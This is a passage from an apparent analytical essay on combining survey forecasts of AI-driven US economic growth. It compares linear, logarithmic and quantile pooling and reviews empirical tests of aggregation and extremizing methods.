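The discarded answers are more troubling. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens, but gives only a 10% chance of growth above 4.5% overall. No distribution for the other scenarios can reconcile these answers, so the team dropped such respondents. For growth to 2030, they dropped 7% of economists, 17% of superforecasters and 22% of AI specialists. Across all the economic questions, the share of economists dropped is 11% to 21% in the main text but 6% to 16% in the appendix. The people dropped tended to say that rapid progress was fairly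 likely and would matter a great deal, and Cunningham's thesis fits them best.

Karger and colleagues also concede that their respondents and scenarios may not capture the views of people in the industry who expect the fastest progress. Few staff at AI companies finished the questionnaire, and the team capped growth at 10% when pooling the distributions to limit the influence of outliers, although some AI specialists forecast much faster growth.

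The 2045–2049 forecasts have a further problem, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 but growth in the late 2040s depends on what happens to AI after that. If progress to 2030 is slow, a quarter of AI specialists still expect growth of 4.3% or more in 2045–2049, compared with 2.6% or more in 2025–2029. Presumably many of them think powerful AI will arrive late. In the table, that view about timing counts as disagreement about the economy, and 24.4 points of the AI specialists' 31.1% come from the merged slow and moderate scenarios.

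The survey result looks sound for economists and superforecasters on growth to 2030, but for the late 2040s it doesn't show how much AI specialists disagree about AI itself. Cunningham is still right that assumptions about AI explain most of the spread between published models. But the surveyed economists gave modest forecasts for the rapid scenario, which shows that they also disagree with the high-growth models about economics.

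### The reasons forecasters gave

The research team used language models to find and count the recurring reasons in respondents' written explanations, then checked the results by hand. Economists who forecast modest growth most often said that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and the personal computer did. Firms have to reorganise and retrain staff first, and the accounts record that work as a cost but leave out the know-how it creates. Several economists therefore expected measured productivity to look weak at first and rise later.

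Others named physical bottlenecks, such as energy, chips and the time it takes to build data centres. "Power plants and robots need to be built first," one wrote. Many also expected ageing, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset some of the gains. A few thought rapid progress could itself reduce output by causing mass exit from the workforce, social unrest or catastrophe.

Slow diffusion is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030 but a weaker one for the late 2040s, when AI would have had 15 to 20 years to spread in the rapid scenario. Yet the economists' median growth forecast under rapid progress rises only from 3.3% to 3.5% between the two periods. Their caution about the later period must rest mainly on bottlenecks, demographics, or a belief that rich economies don't grow much faster than that.

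The most optimistic fifth of respondents, ranked by their unconditional forecasts for 2030, based their forecasts on automated research. According to Karger and colleagues, they expected breakthroughs in science and technology to outweigh every obstacle to growth. Economists agreed that faster research was AI's most promising route to growth, but few based their forecasts on it. Some AI specialists also gave reasons for caution. Those at AI companies cited diminishing returns from AI more often than economists did when explaining their productivity forecasts, and those in AI policy were the most likely to mention an investment bubble.

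### Assumptions that data could test

In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Shenk (2026) traces the differences among published forecasts to three assumptions and proposes data that could test each one.

One disagreement is whether AI can do hard tasks. Acemoglu calls a task easy if success is simple to measure and the steps to it are clear, as in transcribing audio. Diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers is hard, and Acemoglu expects displaced workers to move into such jobs, where AI adds little. Korinek treats difficulty as a continuous scale and expects AI to do increasingly difficult tasks. Acemoglu's growth estimate is 0.71% in total over ten years and Korinek's is 18% a year, so they differ by a factor of about 250, not 25 as Shenk says. Wages could show who is right. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses, teachers and electricians keep theirs, AI is limited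 to easy tasks. If pay gaps between occupations close faster than retraining could explain, AI is doing hard tasks too.

The forecasts also differ in what they assume about institutions. The OECD expects regulation, licensing and liability to slow adoption, and puts the gain at about half a percentage point a year. Goldman Sachs expects investors to fund whatever earns a return, and puts the gain at 1.5 points. Shenk suggests watching whether AI use is speeding up in regulated, labour-intensive sectors such as health care.

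The last disagreement is about whether AI can automate innovation. If it cannot, it should make the economy richer once, as electricity did, and growth should then return to its earlier rate. If it can, the research workforce will grow with the supply of computing power instead of the population. Signs of automated innovation would include more patents per dollar of research spending, less time between starting a project and filing a patent, and a higher success rate in clinical trials.

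In May 2026 Shenk judged the sceptics ahead so far, citing census data that showed AI adoption below 10% in most sectors. He acknowledges that such data are little evidence against people who expect the acceleration to come later. His assumptions don't all fall on one side of the dispute between Cunningham and Karger's team. The assumption about hard tasks is mostly about AI, and the one about institutional friction is about the economy. The one about automated research is about both, because AI has to be able to do the research and the results have to raise output.

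### Four sources of disagreement

Asking what would reduce a disagreement is more useful for combining forecasts than asking whether it is about AI or economics. Forecasters can have different information, use different models of the economy, read the question differently, or be more or less willing to depart from historical rates.

Disagreements that come from different information are the easiest to deal with, because people can share what they know. Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, compares Acemoglu's estimate with one based on data about how people use Anthropic's AI models. Both apply the same theorem to the same list of tasks and find that AI affects tasks accounting for 18% to 20% of wages. But Acemoglu's estimate uses laboratory experiments in which people work 1.2 to 1.6 times faster with AI, while the usage data imply that they work 9 to 12 times faster. The resulting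 productivity gains are 0.06 and 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points a year, respectively. Part of the difference probably arises because people choose to use AI where it helps them most, and better measurement could show how much. New evidence does change experts' views. Fortune (2026) reported in July that recent advances had made Acemoglu more worried about near-term disruption, though this doesn't mean he raised his growth forecast.

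Forecasters with the same information can still use different models of the economy. In the rapid scenario, AI specialists expect faster growth than economists by 2050, but also higher unemployment (8% against 6%), a smaller share of income for workers (40% against 45%) and a lower median household income ($95,000 against $100,000). The specialists seem to expect AI to replace workers, while economists seem to expect workers to change jobs. Forecasters can also agree on growth while using different models. Economists and superforecasters have nearly the same growth medians for this scenario, but economists expect generative AI to assist with 62% of working hours and superforecasters expect 33%. Sharing data won't resolve these differences, but an analyst can ask for forecasts of the intermediate steps, such as adoption, investment and employment, and see over time which model's forecasts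 are wrong.

Respondents also interpreted the question differently. Some of the most optimistic doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure in a transformed world, and wondered whether it would include economic activity in space. Others may have assumed rapid AI progress without capable robots. Weighting the forecasts cannot fix this, because they answer different questions. The remedy is to ask again with a more precise question.

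The hardest disagreement to deal with is over how readily to depart from historical growth rates. Superforecasters relied mainly on past growth, and several economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. Optimists reply that no earlier technology could do its own research. An analyst can at least quantify the disagreement by asking each forecaster for the historical rate she starts from and the probability that AI will break the pattern. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some of the caution may also come from the past growth figures in the questionnaire. A future survey could measure this effect by hiding the figures from a random half of respondents.

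## What do linear and logarithmic pooling do to a split panel?

Better questions remove some of the disagreement between forecasters, but real differences remain over how the economy works and how far growth can depart from past rates. An analyst who wants a single probability distribution has to combine the forecasts with a formula. All sensible formulas give nearly the same result when forecasters nearly agree, but their results differ when forecasters split into camps, most of all on the chance of extreme growth.

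### Three formulas

The linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities. If forecaster i gives an event the probability Pᵢ and has the weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to one, then

linear pool = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) traces the linear pool to a 1961 article by Stone, or even to Laplace. Using the pool amounts to picking one forecaster at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and adopting her forecast. It also suits decisions, because the expected cost under the pool equals the weighted average of the members' expected costs.

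The logarithmic pool multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. For each possible outcome, the analyst raises every forecaster's probability to the power of her weight and multiplies the results. She then divides by the total over all outcomes, so that the pooled probabilities add up to one:

logarithmic pool of outcome x = c × P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ

Here c makes the total probability equal one. For a yes/no event, the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds.

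Suppose one camp puts the probability of growth above 10% at 2%, another puts it at 20%, and the camps have equal weight. The linear pool is their average, 11%. For the logarithmic pool, the analyst converts the probabilities to odds of 1 to 49 and 1 to 4, then takes the square root of their product. This gives odds of 1 to 14, or a probability of 6.7%.

The logarithmic pool is lower because it depends on ratios, which become very large near zero. In a more extreme example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one forecaster puts an event at 0.1% and another at 50%. Their logarithmic pool is about 3%, while their linear pool is about 25%. The linear pool minimizes the average squared distance from the members' probabilities, which ties it to the Brier score. The logarithmic pool is related to the logarithmic score in the same way.

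Quantile averaging works only for quantities, such as growth rates, and the analyst can do it for every percentile, not only the 10th, 50th and 90th. It averages growth rates at a given probability, whereas the linear pool averages probabilities at a given growth rate. The result of quantile averaging depends on the units, so averaging forecasts of GDP in 2050 gives a different answer from averaging forecasts of growth.

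In an extreme case, one forecaster is certain that growth will be 2.5% and another is certain that it will be 10%. The linear pool then gives each figure a 50% chance, and quantile averaging gives 6.25% with complete certainty. The logarithmic pool is undefined, because every outcome has zero probability under at least one of the two forecasts.

### Merging outcomes

Genest and Zidek (1986) reviewed the theory of these formulas in *Combining Probability Distributions*. In much of that theory, researchers state a requirement for a good formula and prove which formulas meet it. One requirement is that the pooled probability of an event should not depend on how finely the analyst divides the other outcomes.

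In the example below, two camps with equal weight forecast growth in three ranges. They give growth above 10% the same chances as before.

| Growth | Cautious camp | Optimistic camp | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 90% | 20% | 55% | 60% |
| 5% to 10% | 8% | 60% | 34% | 31% |
| Above 10% | 2% | 20% | 11% | 9% |

If the questionnaire had asked only whether growth would exceed 10%, the linear pool would still be 11%, but the logarithmic pool would be 6.7% instead of 9%, even though nobody's forecast for growth above 10% had changed. The logarithmic pool differs because the camps disagree strongly about the two lower ranges, and the rescaling step makes every pooled probability depend on that disagreement.

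Linear pools are the only formulas that avoid this problem and also reproduce the panel's view when everyone agrees, provided there are more than two possible outcomes. Dietrich and List, who credit the proof to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway, add that this matters in practice because nobody can change a linear pool by adding or removing agenda items.

The linear pool must give each forecaster the same weight for every event. This matters for a panel of specialists, because an analyst might want to put 80% of the weight on the optimists for growth above 10% and weight both camps equally for the rest. The pooled probabilities for the three ranges would then be 55%, 34% and 16.4%, which add up to more than 100%.

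She can avoid this by splitting the forecast into steps. For example, she could take the probability of rapid AI progress from AI specialists and the growth expected under rapid progress from economists. This gives a consistent distribution because each group's probabilities apply to a separate step. It would change little in the 2026 growth survey, since the groups gave the rapid scenario similar probabilities.

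Survey answers can also be inconsistent. If a forecaster's probabilities don't add up to 100%, the linear pool's probabilities usually won't either. The logarithmic pool's always do, but *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) points out that this is only because the analyst rescales them.

### Learning new evidence

Another requirement is that the pooled forecast should be the same whether new evidence is taken into account before or after the forecasts are combined. Linear pooling doesn't meet this requirement, as an example shows. Suppose new evidence is ten times likelier if growth is going to exceed 10% than if it isn't. The camp that gave such growth a 2% chance should move to 17%, and the camp that gave it a 20% chance should move to 71%. The linear pool of the new forecasts is 44%. If the analyst had pooled the original forecasts first, she would have started from 11%,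 and applying the evidence to that would have given 55%.

The logarithmic pool gives 42% whether the panel updates on the new evidence before or after pooling. Statisticians call a formula with this property externally Bayesian. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that, under certain technical conditions, only the logarithmic pool has it. Dietrich and List note that without this property, someone who controls information can influence the panel's conclusion by choosing when to release it.

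No ordinary formula meets both requirements, a result that *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) attributes to O'Hagan and colleagues. An analyst can meet both by using one forecaster's forecast and ignoring the rest, but that does not combine the forecasts.

The linear pool fails because applying the new evidence to it changes the camps' weights. The optimistic camp thought the evidence more likely than the cautious camp did, so its weight rises from 50% to 70%. An analyst should want this shift if one camp has the right model of the economy and the other has the wrong one. With fixed weights, each camp would keep the same influence however well it had anticipated events.

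The logarithmic pool's advantage also may not apply to forecasts of AI-driven growth. Genest's theorem covers groups whose members all assign the same probability to the evidence given any particular outcome. Economists and AI specialists often disagree about these probabilities. A jump in AI's ability to do research is strong evidence of faster growth to someone who thinks research is the main constraint on the economy, but weak evidence to someone who expects regulation and a shortage of power plants to hold growth back. They would update by different amounts, so the analyst has no single update to apply to the pool.

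Genest and Zidek, along with the statistician Dennis Lindley, criticised any use of these tests. They argued that a pooled distribution need not behave like a person's belief because it is not any one person's belief. That seems right for a published summary of a divided panel, but it is less convincing for a government that plans to use the pool as its own forecast and revise it every year.

### What the forecasters know in common

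Both formulas average, so if every forecaster says 20%, the pool is 20%. Dietrich and List argue that this is correct when everyone has the same information but interprets it differently, and incorrect when each forecaster bases her forecast on separate private evidence.

Suppose two forecasters both start from a 5% chance of growth above 10%, and each then finds independent evidence that raises her forecast to 20%. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 4.75, so someone who knew about both would multiply the original odds of 1 to 19 by 4.75 twice and reach 54%. Dietrich and List call the formula for this multiplicative pooling.

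For growth forecasts, 54% would be unjustified, because the respondents to the growth survey saw the same table of past growth and read many of the same papers and news reports. Staff at AI companies have some private knowledge about systems in development, which is a reason to think that a simple average slightly understates what the whole panel knows. But an analyst would have to guess how much of the staff's evidence is private. If the panelists discuss their forecasts first, they have more information in common, and averaging becomes easier to defend.

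Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can fairly represent a group's opinions, but that the case for it as a way to use the group's evidence is weak. Their argument relies on the updating requirement, so it is somewhat less convincing when the camps disagree about what evidence means.

### Vetoes

If one forecaster gives an outcome zero probability, the logarithmic pool also gives it zero, whatever the others think and however small her weight. Dietrich and List therefore restrict the formula to panels in which nobody assigns a probability of zero. The linear pool averages the zero with the other forecasts. If 64 forecasters give an event a 5% chance and one calls it impossible, their equally weighted linear pool is 4.9%.

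The growth survey asked for percentiles, so no respondent had to give any outcome zero probability. But an analyst who fits curves to those percentiles can accidentally create something close to a veto. The economists' median answers for 2025–2029 were 1%, 2.5% and 4%. A normal curve through those three points gives growth above 10% a chance of less than one in ten billion. An economist who gave these answers said only that growth has a 10% chance of exceeding 4%, which does not imply near-certainty that it will stay below 10%. Yet in a logarithmic pool, the curve's tiny probability would greatly lower the combined probability of such growth, even if other forecasters think it possible.

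An analyst who uses the logarithmic pool should therefore choose curves with fatter tails, or ask the forecasters directly about extreme outcomes. Setting a minimum probability for each outcome would also limit the damage, but the result would then depend on the minimum she picked.

### One peak or two

A useful test pairs the same cautious forecaster with a much more optimistic one, whose percentiles are 5%, 10% and 15%. The optimist's median matches the 75th-percentile forecast among AI specialists for 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario. With normal curves and equal weights, the three formulas give the following results.

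| Formula | Most likely growth | Chance of growth above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Peaks near 2.5% and 10% | 25% |
| Quantile averaging | 6.25% | 7% |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.1% | Less than 0.001% |

The linear pool has two peaks because it adds one curve to the other, and the curves are far apart. Its lowest point between the peaks is at just under 6%, almost where quantile averaging has its single peak. For normal curves, quantile averaging takes the average of the means and of the standard deviations, so the distance between the forecasters' means doesn't widen the result. That distance does widen the linear pool, because the pool's variance equals the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means.

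The logarithmic pool always has one peak when the members' curves are normal. Normal curves are log-concave, meaning their logarithms bend downwards everywhere, and a log-concave curve cannot have two separate peaks. *LLM-Prior* (2025) cites a theorem that the logarithmic pool is the only pooling formula that always preserves log-concavity. The pool's peak lies close to the cautious forecaster's because the formula gives more influence to narrower curves. Her variance is about a ninth to a twelfth of the optimist's, so she has about eleven times as much influence on the pooled mean, although the analyst gave them equal weights.

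That makes sense if the forecaster with the narrower distribution knows more, but on a divided panel she may only be more confident in her model. An economist who thinks a rich country can't grow at 10% will give a narrow distribution, while someone who takes both her argument and the case for automated research seriously will give a wide one.

A linear pool of two equally weighted normal curves with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. In the growth survey, the wide split is among the AI specialists themselves, and the gaps between groups are much smaller than two standard deviations. For 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario, the largest gap between group medians is 1.8 percentage points, but the standard deviations are above 2.3, so two peaks would require a gap of more than 4.6 points.

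### The survey's forecasts under each formula

To apply the formulas, an analyst can fit a normal curve to each group's median percentiles for that scenario. The means are the median forecasts of 3.5% for economists, 4.0% for superforecasters and 5.3% for AI specialists. The 10th and 90th percentiles of a normal curve are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviations are about 2.34 points for the first two groups and 2.73 for the specialists. The results below weight the three groups equally.

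| Formula | Mean growth | 90th percentile | Chance of growth above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 4.3% | 7.6% | 1.7% |
| Quantile averaging | 4.3% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| Logarithmic pool | 4.2% | 7.3% | 0.9% |

The means hardly differ, so someone who needs only a central forecast can use any of the three. The chance of growth above 10% is nearly twice as high in the linear pool as in the logarithmic pool. AI specialists account for 84% of the linear pool's figure, because the chance is 4.3% on their curve, against 0.3% on the economists' and 0.5% on the superforecasters'.

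These small probabilities depend about as much on the choice of curve as on the choice of formula. Normal curves are symmetrical, but the specialists' 90th percentile is 4 points above their median and their 10th percentile only 3 points below it. If the analyst instead sets the upper half of each curve from the median and the 90th percentile alone, the linear pool's chance of growth above 10% rises from 1.7% to 2.7%, and the figure from quantile averaging rises from 1.0% to 1.8%.

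Both sets of figures start from group medians, so they leave out most of the disagreement. Karger and colleagues' headline medians resemble quantile averages, but they based their variance split on linear pools of individual respondents' distributions. In the rapid scenario, the median of the economists' 90th percentiles for 2045–2049 is 7.0%, while the 90th percentile of their linear pool is 8.43%.

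The difference comes from economists who think very fast growth is possible. A quarter of economists put their 90th percentile at 10% or higher. The median 90th percentile doesn't depend on how far above it they are, but in a linear pool they alone add at least 2.5 points to the chance of growth above 10%, because each gives it at least a 10% chance. The effect is smaller for 2025–2029. In the rapid scenario, the economists' median 90th percentile is 5.5% and their linear pool's is 6.42%, while the central forecast rises only from 3.3% to 3.38%.

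The next table compares the chance of growth above 10% under the two approaches, again for 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario.

| Group | Normal curve fitted to the group's median percentiles | Linear pool of individual members |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 5.6% |
| AI specialists | 4.3% | 10.4% |
| Average of the three | 1.7% | 7.0% |

Pooling individual forecasts instead of group medians quadruples the estimated chance of explosive or near-explosive growth. It also changes how much specialists and economists appear to disagree. On the left, specialists think such growth is about 15 times as likely as economists do, and on the right only twice as likely.

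The figures on the right are probably still too low for AI specialists. A quarter of them gave a median of 10% or more, so each of them sees at least a 50% chance of growth of 10% or more. Those people alone should add about 12.5 points to an equally weighted pool, which is more than the published total. The published figure may be lower partly because the team dropped inconsistent answers and gave more weight to people who thought the rapid scenario likely. The cap on growth at 10% may also have contributed.

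The cap also distorts the published measure of spread. The pooled standard deviation in this scenario is 2.74 points for economists and 2.48 for AI specialists, which makes the specialists look more united even though their individual medians vary far more. A linear pool without a cap should be wider than its typical member. Anyone reusing these pools should take the tail probabilities from the individual answers, not calculate them from the standard deviations.

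A linear pool of individual forecasts is not necessarily the best forecast. Karger and colleagues built theirs to show the full range of opinion, and they cite research showing that linear pools of well-calibrated forecasts are miscalibrated. But a summary that leaves out the quarter of the panel who take rare outcomes seriously is a poor starting point for anyone planning for those outcomes.

### Counting heads or counting groups

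Every formula needs weights, and weights by headcount depend on recruitment targets and response rates. The survey team aimed for 150 economists, 100 AI specialists and 50 superforecasters, so meeting these targets would have given economists half of the weight among these three groups. If staff at AI companies had finished the questionnaire at the same rate as AI policy researchers, about 100 would have finished instead of 30, and AI specialists would have easily outnumbered economists.

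Weighting by headcount looks even stranger when the public is included. Because members of the public are cheap to recruit, they gave 286 of the 432 usable sets of answers about growth in 2045–2049, so they would have two-thirds of the weight in a pool of everyone.

The choice of group weights moves the forecast by only about one point. With the right-hand figures in the table above, the chance of growth above 10% is 6.9% if the three groups are weighted by their size in the growth survey and 7.0% if they are weighted equally. It is 8.0% if they are weighted by their size in LEAP, where AI specialists outnumbered economists by more than two to one. An analyst with limited time should therefore first check whether she is pooling individual forecasts or medians, since that moves the figure by about five points.

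Weighting by headcount is still hard to justify when the members of a group share an error, because the fiftieth economist then adds less information than the first. Giving each group equal weight avoids this, but the analyst has to decide what counts as a group. AI specialists get a third of the weight if they are one group, and half if company staff and policy researchers are separate groups. The analyst could also put LEAP's computer scientists with the AI specialists or in a group of their own.

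A different approach, which Dietrich and List describe as supra-Bayesian pooling, drops the idea of a neutral formula. The analyst, or an imaginary decision-maker, starts with her own beliefs about growth and treats each forecast as evidence. She has to estimate how likely economists would be to forecast 3.5% if actual growth were 3%, or 10%, and how strongly their errors correlate with those of the superforecasters. These estimates determine how much each forecast changes her beliefs.

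This handles overlapping information and lopsided recruitment consistently, since a second group that always repeats the first would not change her view. But it requires numbers that nobody has for growth under transformative AI. In practice, an analyst can set the weights by judgment and publish the result for several choices. If she gives AI specialists between 0% and 100% of the weight and divides the rest equally between economists and superforecasters, the linear pool's chance of growth above 10% ranges from 5.3% to 10.4%.

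## Which pooling rule has been more accurate when tested?

Researchers have compared the pooling formulas on flu admissions, geopolitical events, GDP growth and hundreds of questions from a forecasting website. The plain linear pool usually does worse than the other formulas because its forecasts are too cautious. The mathematical explanation for this assumes that the individual forecasters are well calibrated, which may not be true of economists and AI specialists forecasting the 2040s.

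### Why a linear pool of good forecasts is too cautious

Suppose growth over the next five years will be 2.5%, plus an effect from how fast firms adopt AI, plus an independent effect from changes in the labour force. Each effect has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one percentage point. Carla knows only the adoption effect, so she adds it to 2.5% and gives her forecast a standard deviation of one point. David knows only the labour force effect and does the same. Both are perfectly calibrated.

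The mean of their central forecasts includes half of each effect, so its error is half their sum, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The linear pool's standard deviation is typically about 1.2 points, because it adds the spread between the two forecasters to their own uncertainty. Its 80% interval is therefore about 3.1 points wide, when 1.8 would be enough. Quantile averaging gives a standard deviation of one point, which is better but still too large.

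A linear pool of calibrated forecasts is underconfident unless all the forecasts are identical. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, credit Hora (2004) and Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) with showing this underconfidence.

The same thing happens with yes/no questions. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two forecasters have independent clues that are each right 80% of the time. If both clues point to yes, both forecasters say 80%, and their linear pool is also 80%. But the event happens 94% of the time in such cases, because two independent clues that agree are stronger evidence than one.

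Ranjan and Gneiting's correction, the beta-transformed linear pool, passes the pooled probability through the cumulative curve of a beta distribution. When the curve's two parameters both equal 1, the probability does not change. When both equal 3, 80% becomes 94%, 20% becomes 6%, and 50% stays the same. These values are almost exactly right for the two forecasters above. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) extended the method to quantities such as growth by applying the curve to the pooled probability that the quantity falls below each possible value. They proved that the extended method can correct a pool that is too wide or too narrow.

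The analyst has to estimate the curve's parameters from past forecasts and their outcomes. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) does this for weather, where such data are plentiful, but none exist for growth under transformative AI.

### Averaging quantiles or averaging probabilities

The most relevant test is in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013), which compared the two methods on probability forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the Philadelphia Fed's Survey of Professional Forecasters. The paper proved that both methods give the same mean and that averaging quantiles always gives the narrower distribution. Averaging quantiles did better than averaging probabilities (the linear pool), both when the linear pool was underconfident and when it was overconfident. The forecasts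 looked only a year or so ahead, in an economy that was changing slowly.

Epidemiologists have run larger tests because they can score forecasts every week. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health*, combined predictions of weekly flu admissions to American hospitals over two seasons. They used 42 models from 25 teams, covering 54 places, 53 forecast dates and horizons of one to four weeks. The weighted interval score in the table penalises a forecast for wide intervals and for outcomes outside them, so a lower score is better.

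| Method, with equal weights | Weighted interval score | Average error of the central forecast | Outcomes inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the models' quantiles | 18.2 | 27.4 | 92% |
| Linear pool | 19.7 | 27.9 | 99% |
| Mean of the models' quantiles | 20.2 | 29.6 | 89% |
| Simple baseline model | 22.9 | 29.3 | 88% |

In the flu data, the median of the quantiles scored 8% better than the linear pool, whose 95% intervals contained 99% of outcomes. But the mean of the quantiles did slightly worse than the linear pool, and its central forecast was no better than the baseline's. These results favour the median, which ignores how far out the outlying models are, more than quantile averaging in general. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also uses medians of percentiles for its headline figures. Hora and colleagues (2013) showed in *Median Aggregation of Distribution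 Functions* that a median is better calibrated than a mean of probabilities if the experts are independent and well calibrated.

The linear pool did better at some moments in the 2022–2023 season when admissions were changing fast, and its wide intervals included outcomes that the median's intervals missed. For longer-range COVID-19 projections, Shandross and colleagues report that a linear pool without its most extreme values worked best, because the models were overconfident at that range.

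The team tried two curves for the tails of the linear pool, and the scores were the same to two decimal places. But in the growth survey, the choice of curve changed the chance of growth above 10% about as much as the choice of formula did. This is probably because growth forecasters gave only three quantiles, while flu teams submitted 23, from the 1st percentile to the 99th. A future growth survey could avoid much of this problem by also asking for the 1st and 99th percentiles.

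### When the forecasters have different models

Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, simulated a case where forecasters disagree about how the world works. They built four epidemic models with different transmission rates. In one version, two of the models assumed that immunity lasts and two assumed that it wanes. They then simulated ten possible futures, drew 1,000 outcomes from each, and scored both pooling rules with the continuous ranked probability score.

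For total infections over a year, which depend heavily on whether immunity wanes, the linear pool beat quantile averaging in 84% of the simulated outcomes. Quantile averaging put much of its probability between the two outcomes that were likely under the models. The size of the epidemic's peak hardly depends on waning, so the models' forecasts of it differed mainly because of their transmission rates. For peak size, quantile averaging beat the linear pool 54% of the time, and 71% of the time when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates.

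The simulations favour a method that keeps both views, because at least one side was right about immunity in every simulated future, whereas everyone on a real panel can be wrong. Still, when nobody can check the forecasts, it is sensible to follow Howerton and colleagues' advice to average the forecasters' quantiles if they differ because of random error, and to use the linear pool if they hold rival theories.

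Expert studies in other fields also give a reason to distrust the narrow intervals that quantile averaging can produce. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, examined 49 studies in which experts had answered questions with known answers. The quantile averages failed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 28 of the studies, and at the 0.1% level in 15. If experts' intervals are too narrow, averaging their quantiles produces an interval that is also too narrow, while the linear pool at least widens the interval where the experts disagree.

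### Pushing yes/no forecasts away from the middle

For yes/no questions, the usual remedy for an underconfident average is extremizing, or moving the pooled probability further from 50% or some other starting point. A common method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than one. In the example with two independent clues, the pooled odds are 4 to 1, and squaring them gives the correct odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

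Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why this helps. One reason is that probabilities stop at 0 and 1. Someone who should say 95% can err upwards by only 5 points but downwards by much more, so random errors pull the average towards 50%, though not the median. The other reason affects the median too. Each forecaster stays cautious because she knows she lacks some of the evidence, but the group as a whole has more evidence than she does.

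The first large tests came from forecasting tournaments. In *The Good Judgment Project*, Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012) had more than 2,000 people forecast dozens of political events over a year. They tried giving more weight to forecasters who did well on tests of knowledge and intelligence, giving less weight to old forecasts, and extremizing. Extremizing improved accuracy the most, and it worked best when applied to the average forecast. It worked poorly when applied to each person's forecast before averaging, partly because forecasts of 0% or 100% have infinite odds. The median without extremizing came a close second.

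Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a related formula on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The formula takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds, which is the logarithmic pool for a yes/no question, and raises it to a power. It had a better Brier score than the mean, the median, the plain logarithmic pool and a beta-transformed linear pool, according to *Aggregating forecasts*, an online review. The review puts the best power between 1.2 and 3.9, and 69 questions are too few to narrow that range much.

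*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) used a bigger set of 899 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The table gives average penalties with all forecasts weighted equally, regardless of age. The logarithmic penalty is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
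|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities (linear pool) | 0.138 | 0.439 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.418 |
| Geometric mean of odds (logarithmic pool) | 0.130 | 0.410 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized away from 50% | 0.126 | 0.393 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized away from 36% | 0.120 | 0.377 |
| Always forecasting 36% | 0.230 | 0.652 |

Extremizing and the geometric mean together cut the linear pool's Brier penalty by 9%, or by 13% when the starting point was 36% instead of 50%. The 9% improvement is more realistic, because 36% is the share of these questions that resolved as yes, which nobody could have known exactly beforehand. Giving recent forecasts more weight helped about as much as changing the formula, reducing the linear pool's logarithmic penalty from 0.439 to 0.392.

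Extremizing is easy to overdo. On about 850 Metaculus questions, raising the odds to the power 2.5, near the middle of the range from the geopolitical data, gave a worse logarithmic penalty than leaving them unchanged (0.386 against 0.370, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily). As a group, Metaculus forecasters became less underconfident over time, which reduced the need for any correction.

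*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, a 2026 paper on AI forecasting systems, deals with a similar choice of pooling rule. Its system forecasts each question five times and counts a failed run as 50%. If the other four runs give 95%, the failed run lowers the mean of the probabilities by 9 points but lowers the average on the log-odds scale (the geometric mean of the odds) by only 4. An uninformed person who answers 50% has the same effect. This is a good argument for the geometric mean when the outliers are uninformed, but the method is still sensitive to forecasts near zero.

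### How much to extremize

How far to move the average forecast away from a baseline, such as the historical growth rate, depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, studied this for forecasts of quantities, using GDP growth as their example. Their method averages the forecasts, then multiplies the average's distance from the baseline by a fixed factor, which approaches 1.73 as the panel gets larger.

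They chose it to give the best guarantee in the worst case. Each guarantee is a share of the improvement over the baseline, measured in squared error, that someone with all the panel's evidence could achieve. With five forecasters, picking one at random guarantees 20% of that improvement, averaging guarantees 34%, and averaging followed by extremizing guarantees 41%. The last two guarantees require, roughly, that each extra forecaster's evidence adds less than the previous one's.

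A simple formula shows how sensitive the best factor is to overlap. Suppose n calibrated forecasters know equally much, and any two of them share a fraction r of their evidence. The best factor is then

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

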